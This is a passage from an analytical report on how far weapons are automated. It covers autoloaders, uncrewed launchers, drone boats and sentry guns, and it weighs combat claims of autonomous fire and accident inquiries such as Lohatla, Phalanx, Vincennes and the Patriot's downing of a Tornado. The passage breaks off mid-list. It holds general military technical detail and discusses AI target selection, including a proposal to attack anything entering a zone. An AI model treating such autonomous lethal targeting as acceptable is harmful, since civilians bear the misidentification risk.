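The US Army's Autonomous Multi-domain Launcher began as a modified HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher whose standard pod holds six guided rockets. Driverless launchers would accompany crewed ones, so that the same number of soldiers could bring more rockets. "Autonomous" refers mainly to driving, and soldiers remain responsible for the fire mission. The Army has since moved towards a family of such launchers, some for larger missiles, and the controls on a final version could differ from those on the experimental one.

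General descriptions of these launchers, like those of the Navy's missile containers, do not make clear whether the launchers need a new signal for every missile or can store a mission and carry it out after an enemy jams the link.

### Tank autoloaders and uncrewed turrets

Tanks have had autoloaders for longer than most howitzers, and they come in two main forms. The Russian T-72 uses a carousel, a ring of 22 rounds lying flat beneath the turret. When the gunner selects a type of ammunition, the ring turns to bring a matching round under a lift. The gun tilts to a fixed loading angle, the lift raises the shell and its separate charge, and a rammer pushes them into the breech. The tank carries its remaining rounds around the crew compartment. This layout keeps the tank low and light, but a hit that penetrates the hull can set off the ammunition and throw the turret into the air.

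The French Leclerc and the South Korean K2 instead use an autoloader in the bustle, the box at the back of the turret. A conveyor lines up each round with the breech, and the round passes through a small armoured door. If the ammunition explodes, panels in the bustle's roof blow outward, which protects the crew. The machinery takes up space, which limits the supply to 22 ready rounds in the Leclerc and 16 in the K2. Both tanks carry more in the hull.

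The Leclerc and the K2, like the T-72, have a crew of three, who choose the targets. The Leopard 2 A5 and A6M have a crew of four and carry 44 or 37 rounds, according to the German defence ministry's *Waffensysteme und Großgerät der Bundeswehr*.

In a tank with an uncrewed turret, the commander and gunner sit in the hull beside the driver and work the gun through cameras and screens. The Russian T-14 has this three-person layout, and the US Army has adopted it for the M1E3, the planned successor to its current Abrams tanks. KNDS showed a Leopard 2 with the same layout in 2024.

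The crew still sits in the hull for practical reasons. The turret is uncrewed to protect people and save weight, since heavy armour need only surround a small capsule and the ammunition can sit well away from it. An enemy can jam a radio link to a distant operator but not the cable between capsule and gun, and it is hard to steer a 50-tonne vehicle over broken ground using delayed video. Tanks also throw tracks and get stuck, and the crew is usually the first repair team. These reasons have little to do with who should decide to fire. If armies solve the problems of driving and communication, the turret itself will not require anyone to be in the hull.

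### Armed ground robots and sentry guns

Smaller ground robots avoid the loading problem because their machine guns and light cannon are belt-fed. The Estonian THeMIS, a tracked carrier about the size of a small car, can carry a machine gun. Russia's Uran-9 and the American Ripsaw M5 have carried 30-mm cannon, and the Uran-9 also has anti-tank missiles. Armies have used some robots of this kind in combat, but these robots are designed to have a remote operator decide whether to fire.

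The weapon is usually a remote weapon station, like the one on Archer's cab roof. Archer's station holds a 12.7-mm machine gun with an ammunition belt in a box at its side, a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. On many stations, the operator marks a target and software keeps the gun pointed at it. To make the weapon autonomous, a designer would need to add software that also marks the target and fires the gun. These software changes would not be visible from outside the robot.

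South Korea's sentry guns show how hard it can be to tell whether anyone has made that change. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras and tracking software, to guard the border with North Korea. Reports in the late 2000s said it could fire by itself in one mode. The company denied this in 2010, saying the gun could watch automatically but not shoot automatically at what it detected.

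Engineers at DoDAAM, which makes the larger Super aEgis II, said in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give permission to shoot. If that account is right, only a software lock prevents the Super aEgis II from firing autonomously, and DoDAAM could presumably remove it for a customer who asked.

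Arms makers such as DoDAAM and Samsung have reason to boast of autonomy at trade fairs and to deny it when journalists ask about killer robots. DoDAAM's admission is somewhat more persuasive than Samsung's denial because DoDAAM specified what changed and why. But both are press statements, and only a technical manual or an independent inspection could establish what a particular gun on the border can do. This matters there because a camera may not be able to tell a defector from an attacker.

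The table compares the main designs. Its last column rates the public evidence on who or what fires the weapon. This evidence is generally weaker than the evidence on loading.

| Weapon | Ready rounds | Who loads | Who selects the target | Who fires | People aboard | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer 6x6 | 21 | Machine | Observer or command post | Crew in cab; extent of automatic firing unclear | Usually 3–4 | Fair: maker's brochures, vague on firing |
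| RCH 155 | 30 | Machine | Observer or command post | Crew; autonomous firing promised for the future | 2 | Fair: maker's pages, which differ on future plans |
| K9A2 | 48 | Machine | Command system assigns it | Crew | 3 | Fair: trade press quoting the maker |
| NMESIS | 2 missiles | Arrive in canisters | Marines; missile then recognises the ship | Marines, remotely | None | Fair: official descriptions, silent on loss of link |
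| US Army autonomous launcher | 6 rockets | Arrive in a pod | Soldiers | Soldiers, remotely | None needed | Weak: experimental design |
| T-72 | 22 | Carousel | Crew | Crew | 3 | Good: old and well-documented design |
| Leclerc | 22 | Bustle autoloader | Crew | Crew | 3 | Good: well-documented design |
| K2 | 16 | Bustle autoloader | Crew | Crew | 3 | Good: well-documented design |
| T-14 | About 32 | Machine | Crew in hull | Crew in hull | 3 | Weak: Russian claims, few tanks built |
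| SGR-A1 | One belt | Belt feed | Software detects people | Operator, according to the maker | None | Weak: conflicting reports |
| Super aEgis II | One belt | Belt feed | Software detects people | Operator, after entering a password | None | Weak: maker's statements to the press |

### What still needs people

Resupply has advanced furthest towards automation, but even the K10 has a crew, and someone must fill it. Archer's system is less automatic than its brochures suggest. A container on a truck carries up to 100 rounds, and BAE claims a refill takes five minutes, while the Ukrainian ministry says eight. The online history describes two people lifting shells into the magazine with a crane, pushing the propellant along a chute and then putting it into the magazine by hand. Sensors check that what they have loaded matches the data in the computer. No robot comparable to the K10 exists for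 NMESIS, so Marines use lifting equipment to replace its missiles.

The K9A3 concept and the Army's launcher both depend on vehicles that follow one another or drive themselves to a firing point. Less effort has gone into automating refuelling. Archer can drive up to 650 km on one tank of fuel, so an uncrewed version could go some days between refuellings if it mostly stood still, but a person would have to refuel it.

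Repairs will probably keep people near these guns longest. Crews of the first four Archers in Swedish service had filed around 500 problem reports by April 2014, about six months after delivery. In Ukraine, some crews have a technician in the seat meant for an observer, and mechanics have had to work out for themselves how far past the Swedish wear limit they can safely use a barrel. Gunners coming from older howitzers also need a much deeper knowledge of the computer and of how to manage faults, according to a Swedish instructor quoted in the British Army's *British Gunners take aim and fire Swedish Archer for the first time*.

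Misfires are the hardest fault to leave to a machine. If the propellant fails to ignite, a shell left in a hot barrel can explode. A crew normally waits, tries again and, if that fails, removes the charge. Archer has a backup lanyard for misfires caused by a failure in the remote firing system, but someone has to pull it. The RCH 155 has built-in test equipment and what KNDS calls "degraded operating modes", which let the gun keep operating when part of the automation has failed. Its two-person crew can judge whether that is safe. An uncrewed version would need either a remote operator who can see enough to make that judgement or a prewritten rule for when the gun must stop.

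## Trials and combat: what armed uncrewed platforms have done

Brochures and budget papers rarely specify who gives the command to fire, so this section looks at actual firings. Since about 2020, the US Navy has fired missiles and rockets from several boats with nobody aboard, and Ukraine has used armed uncrewed boats and ground robots in combat. In the cases where the firing decision is described in detail, a person usually made it remotely. Some autonomous attacks have also been claimed, but none of the claims examined here rests on independent evidence.

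### Missiles and rockets fired from uncrewed boats

In early September 2021, the Pentagon released a short video of an SM-6 missile launching from Ranger, a converted supply ship 59 metres long. Janes dated the test to late 2020. The missile came from a container on deck that held four, according to TWZ (The War Zone). The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021) reprinted the Pentagon's post, which praised the concept but did not mention a target, a hit or who gave the command. The ship may have had people aboard, since Popular Science's *Watch an uncrewed Navy 'ghost boat' fire live missiles* notes that many of the Navy's uncrewed vessels can carry sailors to monitor them and steer if necessary. The video is good evidence that such a ship can launch a missile from a container on its deck, but it does not show who or what fired it.

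During Exercise Digital Talon on 23 October 2023, a U.S. Navy T38 Devil Ray speedboat launched small munitions at a target boat in international waters off the Arabian Peninsula and scored a direct hit each time. A human operator at a robotics centre ashore made the engagement decisions, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). The weapon was the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition. This is a small drone with a camera that can circle until its operator directs it into a target. An operator with a working link can therefore look at the target after launch, which a howitzer crew usually can't. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Littoral Combat Ship, Unmanned Systems Pair Up to Advance Lethality* describes a second exercise with the same boat and weapon, in which an operator ashore again made the decisions.

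A larger boat, the Common Unmanned Surface Vessel (CUSV), fired six Poniard guided rockets off Key West, Florida, in late 2023 and hit every target, Janes reported, citing the Navy's programme office. A drone aircraft supplied the targeting data and assessed the damage. The Navy fired more Poniards from a CUSV on 12 July 2024 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Conducts Successful Live-Fire Demonstration at RIMPAC 2024* (2024).

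In April 2026 the Navy returned to Key West for an exercise called FLEX. A DVIDS photograph caption, *FLEX 2026 in Key West, Florida* (2026), names Chief Operations Specialist Shanard Wade as the sailor who launched a rocket from a Tsunami drone boat, a detail official accounts seldom give. DroneXL (2026) identifies the rocket as the laser-guided APKWS. Archer (2026), a Navy officer, wrote in *Southern Command, 4th Fleet Complete FLEX in Key West* that the exercise destroyed several captured drug boats, but did not say which weapon destroyed any of them.

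A CUSV at the same exercise carried BRAWL, a rotating launcher that can hold 46 of these rockets, a large supply of ready rounds for a boat about 12 metres long. Neither Army Recognition's *U.S. Textron Arms CUSV Drone Boat With BRAWLR Launcher* (2026) nor NextGen Defense (2026) reports that the launcher fired, and both list data-link reliability and reloading at sea among the unsolved problems.

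The best-publicised test came at RIMPAC 2026, where a 20-metre Saildrone Surveyor, which can stay at sea for months, fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGMs) near Hawaii. The boat used target data for a craft standing in for a fast enemy boat, and the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System handled the firing. Saildrone (2026) announced that the test had made autonomous naval firepower an operational reality, but the same announcement describes the engagement system as remotely operated.

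Saildrone's boat can apparently sail itself, but a person seems to have fired the missiles in its test with Lockheed Martin. TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026) interprets the test the same way. However, neither Saildrone nor Lockheed Martin (2026) identifies that person or explains what they had to approve, and neither claims a hit. The launcher holds two missiles and cannot reload itself at sea. The two companies went from concept to firing in six months by combining existing products, which suggests that other builders could arm a commercial boat about as quickly.

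### Two exercises against old warships

Navies often sink retired ships for practice, and American drones have recently taken part. On or about 28 September 2025, the crewed warship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one drone boat against the former frigate USS Simpson in the Atlantic. The drones made three strikes in an attack that sank the ship. According to a Navy spokesperson cited in Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026), staff at an operations centre ashore commanded most of the exercise. One of them monitored the status of every drone.

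Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), a summary of the Defense One article, describes the Simpson as the first of its kind to fall to an "autonomous swarm". Someone who read only the summary would count this as an autonomous attack, but the Defense One article describes people in command. The summary also states that a portable data centre processed images of more than twenty classes of ship, whereas the Navy had said that delays, including a hurricane, kept the equipment from processing much of the exercise data.

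The sinking of the former USS Peleliu on 17 July 2026 is a better candidate for an autonomous attack. A GARC, a 16-foot drone boat from the company BlackSea, struck the ship with a 1,000-pound payload. An anonymous source familiar with the operation told TWZ that the boat had used a "full autonomy package", Anduril's Lattice software, and made an "end-to-end attack" (Newdick, 2026, *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu*). If so, software may have controlled the boat from the start of its run to the impact. But people had chosen the Peleliu as the target long before, and there is no indication that the boat had to pick it out from other ships. No published data support the source's claim of autonomy, which covers steering and perhaps the attack.

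### Accidents in tests

Some trials have gone wrong before anyone fired a weapon. In July 2025, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. The second boat apparently continued on its course afterwards (The Maritime Executive, 2025). One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its competitor Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and confirmed them with two sources.

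A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

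Video provides strong evidence of the collision. The evidence for its cause is weaker because it comes from one anonymous person, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Reuters does not report weapons on any of the boats, and an engine control fault would not necessarily affect a firing circuit, particularly one protected by a separate interlock. Still, boats from established suppliers moved or stopped unexpectedly during a supervised test meant to show off the technology, and the people nearby could not react in time.

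Communications caused trouble in the Simpson exercise too. The commander paused most drone flights for a few days while engineers looked into suspected interference.

### Combat at sea

Ukraine first used its sea drones mainly as explosive boats that operators steered into Russian ships, and later added missiles. In December 2024 it claimed to have shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter with a missile from a Magura drone boat. Lieutenant General Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, claimed that Magura boats shot down two Su-30 fighters over the Black Sea on 2 May 2025 with American-made Sidewinder missiles. He told TWZ that three boats took part and two fired (*Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, 2025).

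Video shows one of the two aircraft going down, and Russian commentators acknowledged its loss. Budanov said there was no imagery of the other and that, according to preliminary reports, its crew had died. TWZ could not verify his account. His account also does not establish who gave the command to launch. A Sidewinder follows its target's heat by itself after launch, but the boat probably had to turn towards the aircraft first so that the missile could detect it.

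Drone boats were next armed with gun turrets. In September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced that a Sargan-3000 drone boat had sunk a Russian drone boat with a 12.7-mm machine gun. It called this the first battle between uncrewed boats. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) treated this as a Ukrainian claim. TechRadar's *First-ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (2026) cautioned that no independent source had confirmed the sinking and that neither side had published video of the moment of destruction. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* (2026) described a video in which the turret fires several rounds, at least one explosion follows and the Russian boat sinks bow first. The video makes the sinking more believable, although it also comes from the Ukrainian navy.

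TechRadar's headline calls both boats autonomous, but its article describes naval crews steering the Ukrainian one towards its target. The gun was on a Protector, a remote weapon station from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Ukraine has moved older Protectors from donated armoured vehicles to boats and added technology that tracks a target and calculates how to hit it. A remote operator then authorises the engagement, according to Shephard's *Ukraine turns legacy Kongsberg land turrets into semi-autonomous USV weapons*, which draws on information from a Kongsberg spokesperson. If crews use the turret as described, there is a human in the loop.

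In October the navy released video of a Sargan-3000 shooting down a Shahed, a Russian attack drone. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) describes this as a fight between two operators, because a Russian was steering the Shahed by radio. A second victory over a Russian boat followed, this time with what the navy described as an automatically controlled turret, according to *Dronele navale ale Ucrainei au ajuns să se confrunte direct* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The article defines an automatic turret as one that can be aimed and used without an operator physically handling the gun, so a turret counts as automatic even when a person fires every burst.

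Ukraine's security service showed journalists two armed versions of its Sea Baby naval drone in October 2025, one with a ten-round rocket launcher and one with a machine gun. Militarnyi's *SSU Presents New Generation of Sea Baby Naval Drones* (2025) reports that the gun mount acquires and recognizes targets automatically, and a general told the Associated Press (2025) that the boats had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. At the same demonstration, operators controlled the boats from screens in a van. A person may still decide whether to fire after the software labels a vessel as hostile, and a demonstration cannot show how crews use the boats in combat.

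The United States first used drone boats in combat on 12 July 2026, when three Saronic Corsairs hit the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. U.S. Central Command announced the attack in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), and Schogol's *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes* (2026) added a statement from the maker. Neither source explains how the boats reached their targets or whether anyone could have stopped them in the final approach. Hitting a building at known coordinates would not require software to choose the target. A person could have selected the building, and the boat could have steered itself there after losing contact, much as a cruise missile does. But Newdick also lists an Iranian midget submarine among the targets, and because a submarine can move, someone or something may have had to find it.

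### Armed robots and turrets on land

Russia tried its cannon-armed robot, the Uran-9, in Syria. In 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that operators had lost contact with the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. He said they could control it only within about 300 to 500 metres, and that the cannon fired late six times and failed once. His account is more credible than the usual praise because Russian officials had good reason to keep quiet about these faults. Press reports of the talk left unclear what the robot would do with its gun while out of contact, which is the most important question for the safety of people nearby.

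In Ukraine, both armies have used smaller robots with machine guns or grenade launchers. Russia sent some into an attack near Avdiivka in early 2024, where Ukrainian aerial drones destroyed them. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade claimed to have attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and aerial drones, without infantry. A Ukrainian officer later told journalists that a single machine-gun robot had held a position for 45 days, reloaded and serviced about every 48 hours. These are mostly claims by the units involved, but in all of them soldiers operated the robots from a distance. If the 45-day figure is right, a robot can hold a position for weeks without choosing its own targets, provided the control link works and people can reach the gun to reload it.

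The gun turrets around Kyiv are harder to classify. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced on 4 October 2026 that the city had more than 12 and that eight more would follow in the surrounding region. The next day his adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov described them as machine guns controlled by artificial intelligence, according to UA.News' *The Navy showed how the Sargan 3000 maritime drone took down* (2026). An air force spokesman added that they could shoot down jet-powered Russian drones, though only at short range. Beskrestnov's description could apply to a turret that aims itself but waits for a soldier to fire, or to one that aims and fires by itself.

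A turret that did both would resemble Phalanx on a ship, because it would defend a fixed area mainly against machines. The main dangers to people would be the software mistaking a helicopter or light aircraft for a drone, and stray bullets falling on the city. Operators could reduce the first danger by switching the turrets on only when they knew an attack was under way.

### Software that proposes targets

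AI can also influence who dies without controlling any weapon. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, up to 37,000 at one point. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. News organisations reported that American forces also used AI software to propose targets during the 2026 strikes on Iran.

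Neither case involved an autonomous weapon system under the definition used here, since a person approved the target and people or ordinary guided weapons carried out the attack. Neither is therefore evidence that machines already fire on their own. But an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may understand the attack no better than one who turns on an automatic gun. If the officers' account is accurate, the Gaza case shows that people can approve attacks with little understanding of them, and the same risk applies to an operator who authorises shots from a drone boat.

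### What happens when the link is jammed

Almost all the remote control described above depends on a radio or satellite link, which an enemy will try to jam, so makers advertise boats that can keep operating without one. At a naval exhibition in 2026, Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises the company Scientific Systems, argued that a product that needs communications is already out of date. He suggested that the Navy could draw a "geographic fence" around an area of sea and tell drone boats, "If anything comes in there, hit it." Brian Fitzpatrick of BlackSea said that a boat that has lost contact can continue its mission "depending on what the mission is", but added that his company was not building killer robots. Both statements appear in *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves* (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026).

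"Continue its mission" could mean, for example, that the boat sails home, keeps patrolling with its weapons locked, or rams a ship that an operator had already approved as a target. Some small aerial drones in Ukraine do something similar to the last of these. The pilot marks a target, and software holds the aim after jamming cuts the link. Fitzpatrick's words are compatible with all three possibilities, and none of them requires the boat to choose a target itself. The article infers that his company's boats might take offensive action without contact, but it does not quote him as saying so.

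Loiselle's fence is different because a boat that attacks whatever enters an area selects its own targets. He imagined a thousand boats, each patrolling a square mile. A merchant ship at 15 knots would cross a square mile in about three and a half minutes, so it could pass through several boats' areas before anyone identified it. If the link were jammed, nobody could call the boats off. The fence would be safest in waters that civilians had already left, but ships fleeing a war or carrying the wounded may have no other route.

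Loiselle has a good argument for some autonomy. If drone boats stop whenever they lose contact, an enemy with a jammer can cheaply defeat the whole fleet. The argument is strongest for navigation and for completing an attack that someone has approved, and much weaker for letting the boat find new targets, where a mistake could sink a ferry. Loiselle was also promoting a boat, the Venom, that the Navy had not bought. His remarks are decent evidence that suppliers are prepared to offer this kind of weapon, but not that any navy has deployed it.

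### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of an autonomous attack on people concerns an aerial drone, the Kargu-2, which is a small loitering munition with four rotors made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a report that covered fighting near Tripoli the year before. The panel wrote that retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Within weeks of noticing the passage, news outlets were running headlines that said a robot had hunted down humans on its own for the first time.

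The passage does not establish this. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which attacks involved the Kargu-2 and which involved ordinary remotely piloted drones. The phrase "remotely engaged" even suggests that there was an operator. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or any particular strike in which one chose its own target. It also described how the weapons were programmed, but operators may control a weapon manually throughout a battle even if it has an autonomous mode.

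The panel was investigating whether countries had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo, which helps to explain the gap. Wreckage of a Kargu-2 is good evidence of a breach, whatever mode the drone was in when it crashed.

STM's chief executive told the newspaper Nikkei in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. There is some reason to doubt this, because STM had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy and had an obvious motive to play it down once the UN report became famous. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that an autonomous attack was quite possible. A Kargu-2 may have attacked someone in Libya without an operator's approval, but the public evidence is not enough to distinguish that from an attack by remote control.

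### Why outsiders cannot see who fired

In nearly every case in this section, it is hard to tell how much control a person had over the decision to fire. Video of a drone boat turning its gun and shooting at another boat would look the same whether an operator had pressed a button for that burst, approved the target ten minutes earlier, or only switched on a mode in which the software selected targets.

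Other evidence helps only a little. An active radio link might just be carrying video to an operator who has no part in the firing, and if jamming cut the link, the operator might already have approved the attack. Many of these weapons destroy themselves when they attack. When engineers do recover a wreck, they can sometimes show that its software was able to choose targets, but not whether anyone had turned that function on.

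Statements by the people involved supply some of the missing evidence, but armies, like arms makers, have mixed incentives. An army may exaggerate human control to reassure allies, or blame software for an attack that an officer ordered. The table sorts the main cases by what the public evidence supports. "Confirmed" means that the user, the maker or an official described a person in control, whether or not an outsider checked. Several cases are in a separate row because no one has disclosed enough to classify them.

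| What the evidence supports | Cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote fire confirmed | Digital Talon, 2023 | US Navy: an operator ashore made the decisions |
| | Rocket from a Tsunami boat, 2026 | US Navy caption names the sailor who launched it |
| | Sargan-3000 with Protector turret, 2026 | Shephard: a remote operator authorises each engagement |
| | Uran-9 in Syria | Russian researcher described remote control and its failures |
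| Firing decision not disclosed | SM-6 from Ranger, released 2021 | Pentagon video and post |
| | JAGMs from a Saildrone, 2026 | Makers describe a remotely operated system but no firer |
| | Missiles from Magura boats, 2024–25 | Ukrainian claims, with partial video and Russian acknowledgement of one Su-30 |
| | Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, 2026 | Central Command announced the strike, not how it worked |
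| Autonomous fire claimed or implied | Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | UN panel described programming, not a specific killing |
| | GARC against the ex-Peleliu, 2026 | Anonymous source; people had chosen the target |
| | Turrets around Kyiv, 2026 | Adviser called them AI-controlled; unclear who fires |
| Autonomous fire shown by independent evidence | None of these cases | |

The empty last row is only weak evidence that autonomous attacks have not happened, because outsiders would have had little chance of recognising one and the armies most likely to know have reasons to keep it secret. The empty row also means that nobody can yet use combat experience with these platforms to estimate how often an autonomous one would attack the wrong person.

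To settle a case, an investigator would need the weapon's time-stamped log, a record of commands from the operator's console, and some assurance that nobody had altered either. The militaries in these cases have not published such records. Official inquiries have obtained comparable data for some older, crewed air-defence systems that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

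## Accident investigations: automatic weapons that hit the wrong target

Accidents often leave better evidence than combat, because an armed force that has hit its own people usually wants to know why and can collect the logs and wreckage and interview witnesses. The best inquiries reconstruct what the weapon detected, what its operators saw and how long they had to react. The weapons in this section all had crews and followed fixed rules, so the cases are mainly evidence about faults that fire the gun and automatic modes that wrongly classify people as valid targets.

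### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African army's Lohatla training ground, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along its own line of guns. It killed nine soldiers and, according to early reports, injured between 11 and 15 others. The gun has two 35-mm barrels, an automatic feed and computerised aiming.

The battery had five guns in position. One jammed, and technicians repaired it. The accident happened immediately afterwards, according to a Mail & Guardian report relayed in the defence blog post *Unintended Consequences of Armed Robots in Modern Conflict* (MountainRunner, 2007). Another blog, Lemonodor (2007), quotes an account in which the guns resumed firing, the repaired gun swung completely to the left, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots. The burst hit the next gun and killed or injured members of every gun crew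 on that side.

Press reports disagree about the number of rounds fired. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the day after the accident, reports that the gun sprayed hundreds of explosive shells until it had emptied a "twin 250-round auto-loader magazine". The account on Lemonodor gives at most 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That time must be wrong, because each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly one every eighth of a second. At that rate, a burst of 15 to 20 shots would last about two seconds, and 250 rounds from each barrel would last 27. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) also describes a very short burst, but reports that it ended when the gun ran out of ammunition. Both versions could be partly right if the gun had only a few shells left.

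Whether anyone could have stopped the gun depends partly on how long it fired. The Mail & Guardian reported that an artillery officer risked her life trying to stop it and failed. She could hardly have reached it in two seconds, but she might have in 27 if she had approached while it was swinging about and firing explosive shells. If people had been feeding the gun by hand, they could have cut a long burst short by ducking or running away, but a two-second burst would have ended before they could react. In either version, the gun stopped when it ran out of ammunition.

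Much of the early coverage treated the gun as a robot with a software fault. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) repeated a report from ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that investigators were considering a software fault. Richard Young, who had watched firing trials of the gun, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times. He said the testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop it from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. Oerlikon took no part in the upgrade that automated the guns because South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time.

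Others suspected a mechanical fault from the start. An army spokesman said the gun appeared to have jammed before "some sort of explosion" and then fired uncontrollably, according to MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran, who edited a Jane's reference work on air defence, suggested that the propellant of a jammed shell might have gone off and ignited the ammunition beside the gun, which would have sent the turret spinning.

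The military board of inquiry later reported a mechanical cause. Its finding deserves more weight than the early theories because its members could examine the gun, while Young was describing earlier trials and O'Halloran was reasoning from a distance. But the board belonged to the armed forces that had automated the gun. The automation is also still relevant if the cause was mechanical, because a broken part can do more damage when motors turn the barrels and a machine feeds them than when people turn and load the gun by hand.

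Preventing such accidents doesn't depend much on settling the dispute over software. The testers' rope was a crude attempt to keep the barrels within a safe arc. A solid stop would be stronger, as would an interlock that breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrels leave that arc. Either could have protected the neighbouring crews whether a computer or a broken part had turned the gun. But an interlock would not have helped if heat set off the shells, as O'Halloran theorised.

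### Three accidents with Phalanx

Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic close-in gun, has hit friendly ships and aircraft at least three times. On 10 October 1989, USS El Paso was practising against a target drone off the American east coast. Its Phalanx hit the drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The falling wreck evidently still met the computer's criteria for a threat, although a sailor watching could have seen that the drone had been shot down.

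On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile at a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and apparently fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit Missouri, about three kilometres away, without seriously injuring anyone. Both ships' defences worked more or less as designed, but they interfered with each other.

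On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range, so the decisive mistake was the officer's, and the gun then did not distinguish the aircraft from the target.

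An alert operator with an override switch would probably have made no difference in any of these cases, because the harm came within about one burst. A no-fire sector, which blocks the gun from shooting in a given direction, might have protected Iwo Jima and Missouri. But ships change position constantly, so a person or a system has to keep updating the sector.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The worst of these accidents involved no automatic firing. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

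The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data recorded by Aegis. The system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and received a civilian identification code from it. Yet sailors in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a military code. The inquiry attributed these errors largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to fit new information to a conclusion they had already reached.

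The Vincennes case is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that a human in the loop will prevent mistakes. A simple automatic rule against firing on climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared the airliner, though an enemy could exploit such a rule by imitating an airliner. The system's design also contributed to the mistake. Its main display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators under fire had to compare successive altitude readings. The captain had only a few minutes between the first warning and his decision, and he spent much of that time directing the fight with the gunboats.

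### Patriot and the Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began his descent, the battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the Patriot crew. Patriot sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The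 crew launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and it killed both men in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found several separate weaknesses behind the mistake:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq had. A Tornado descending to land met them.

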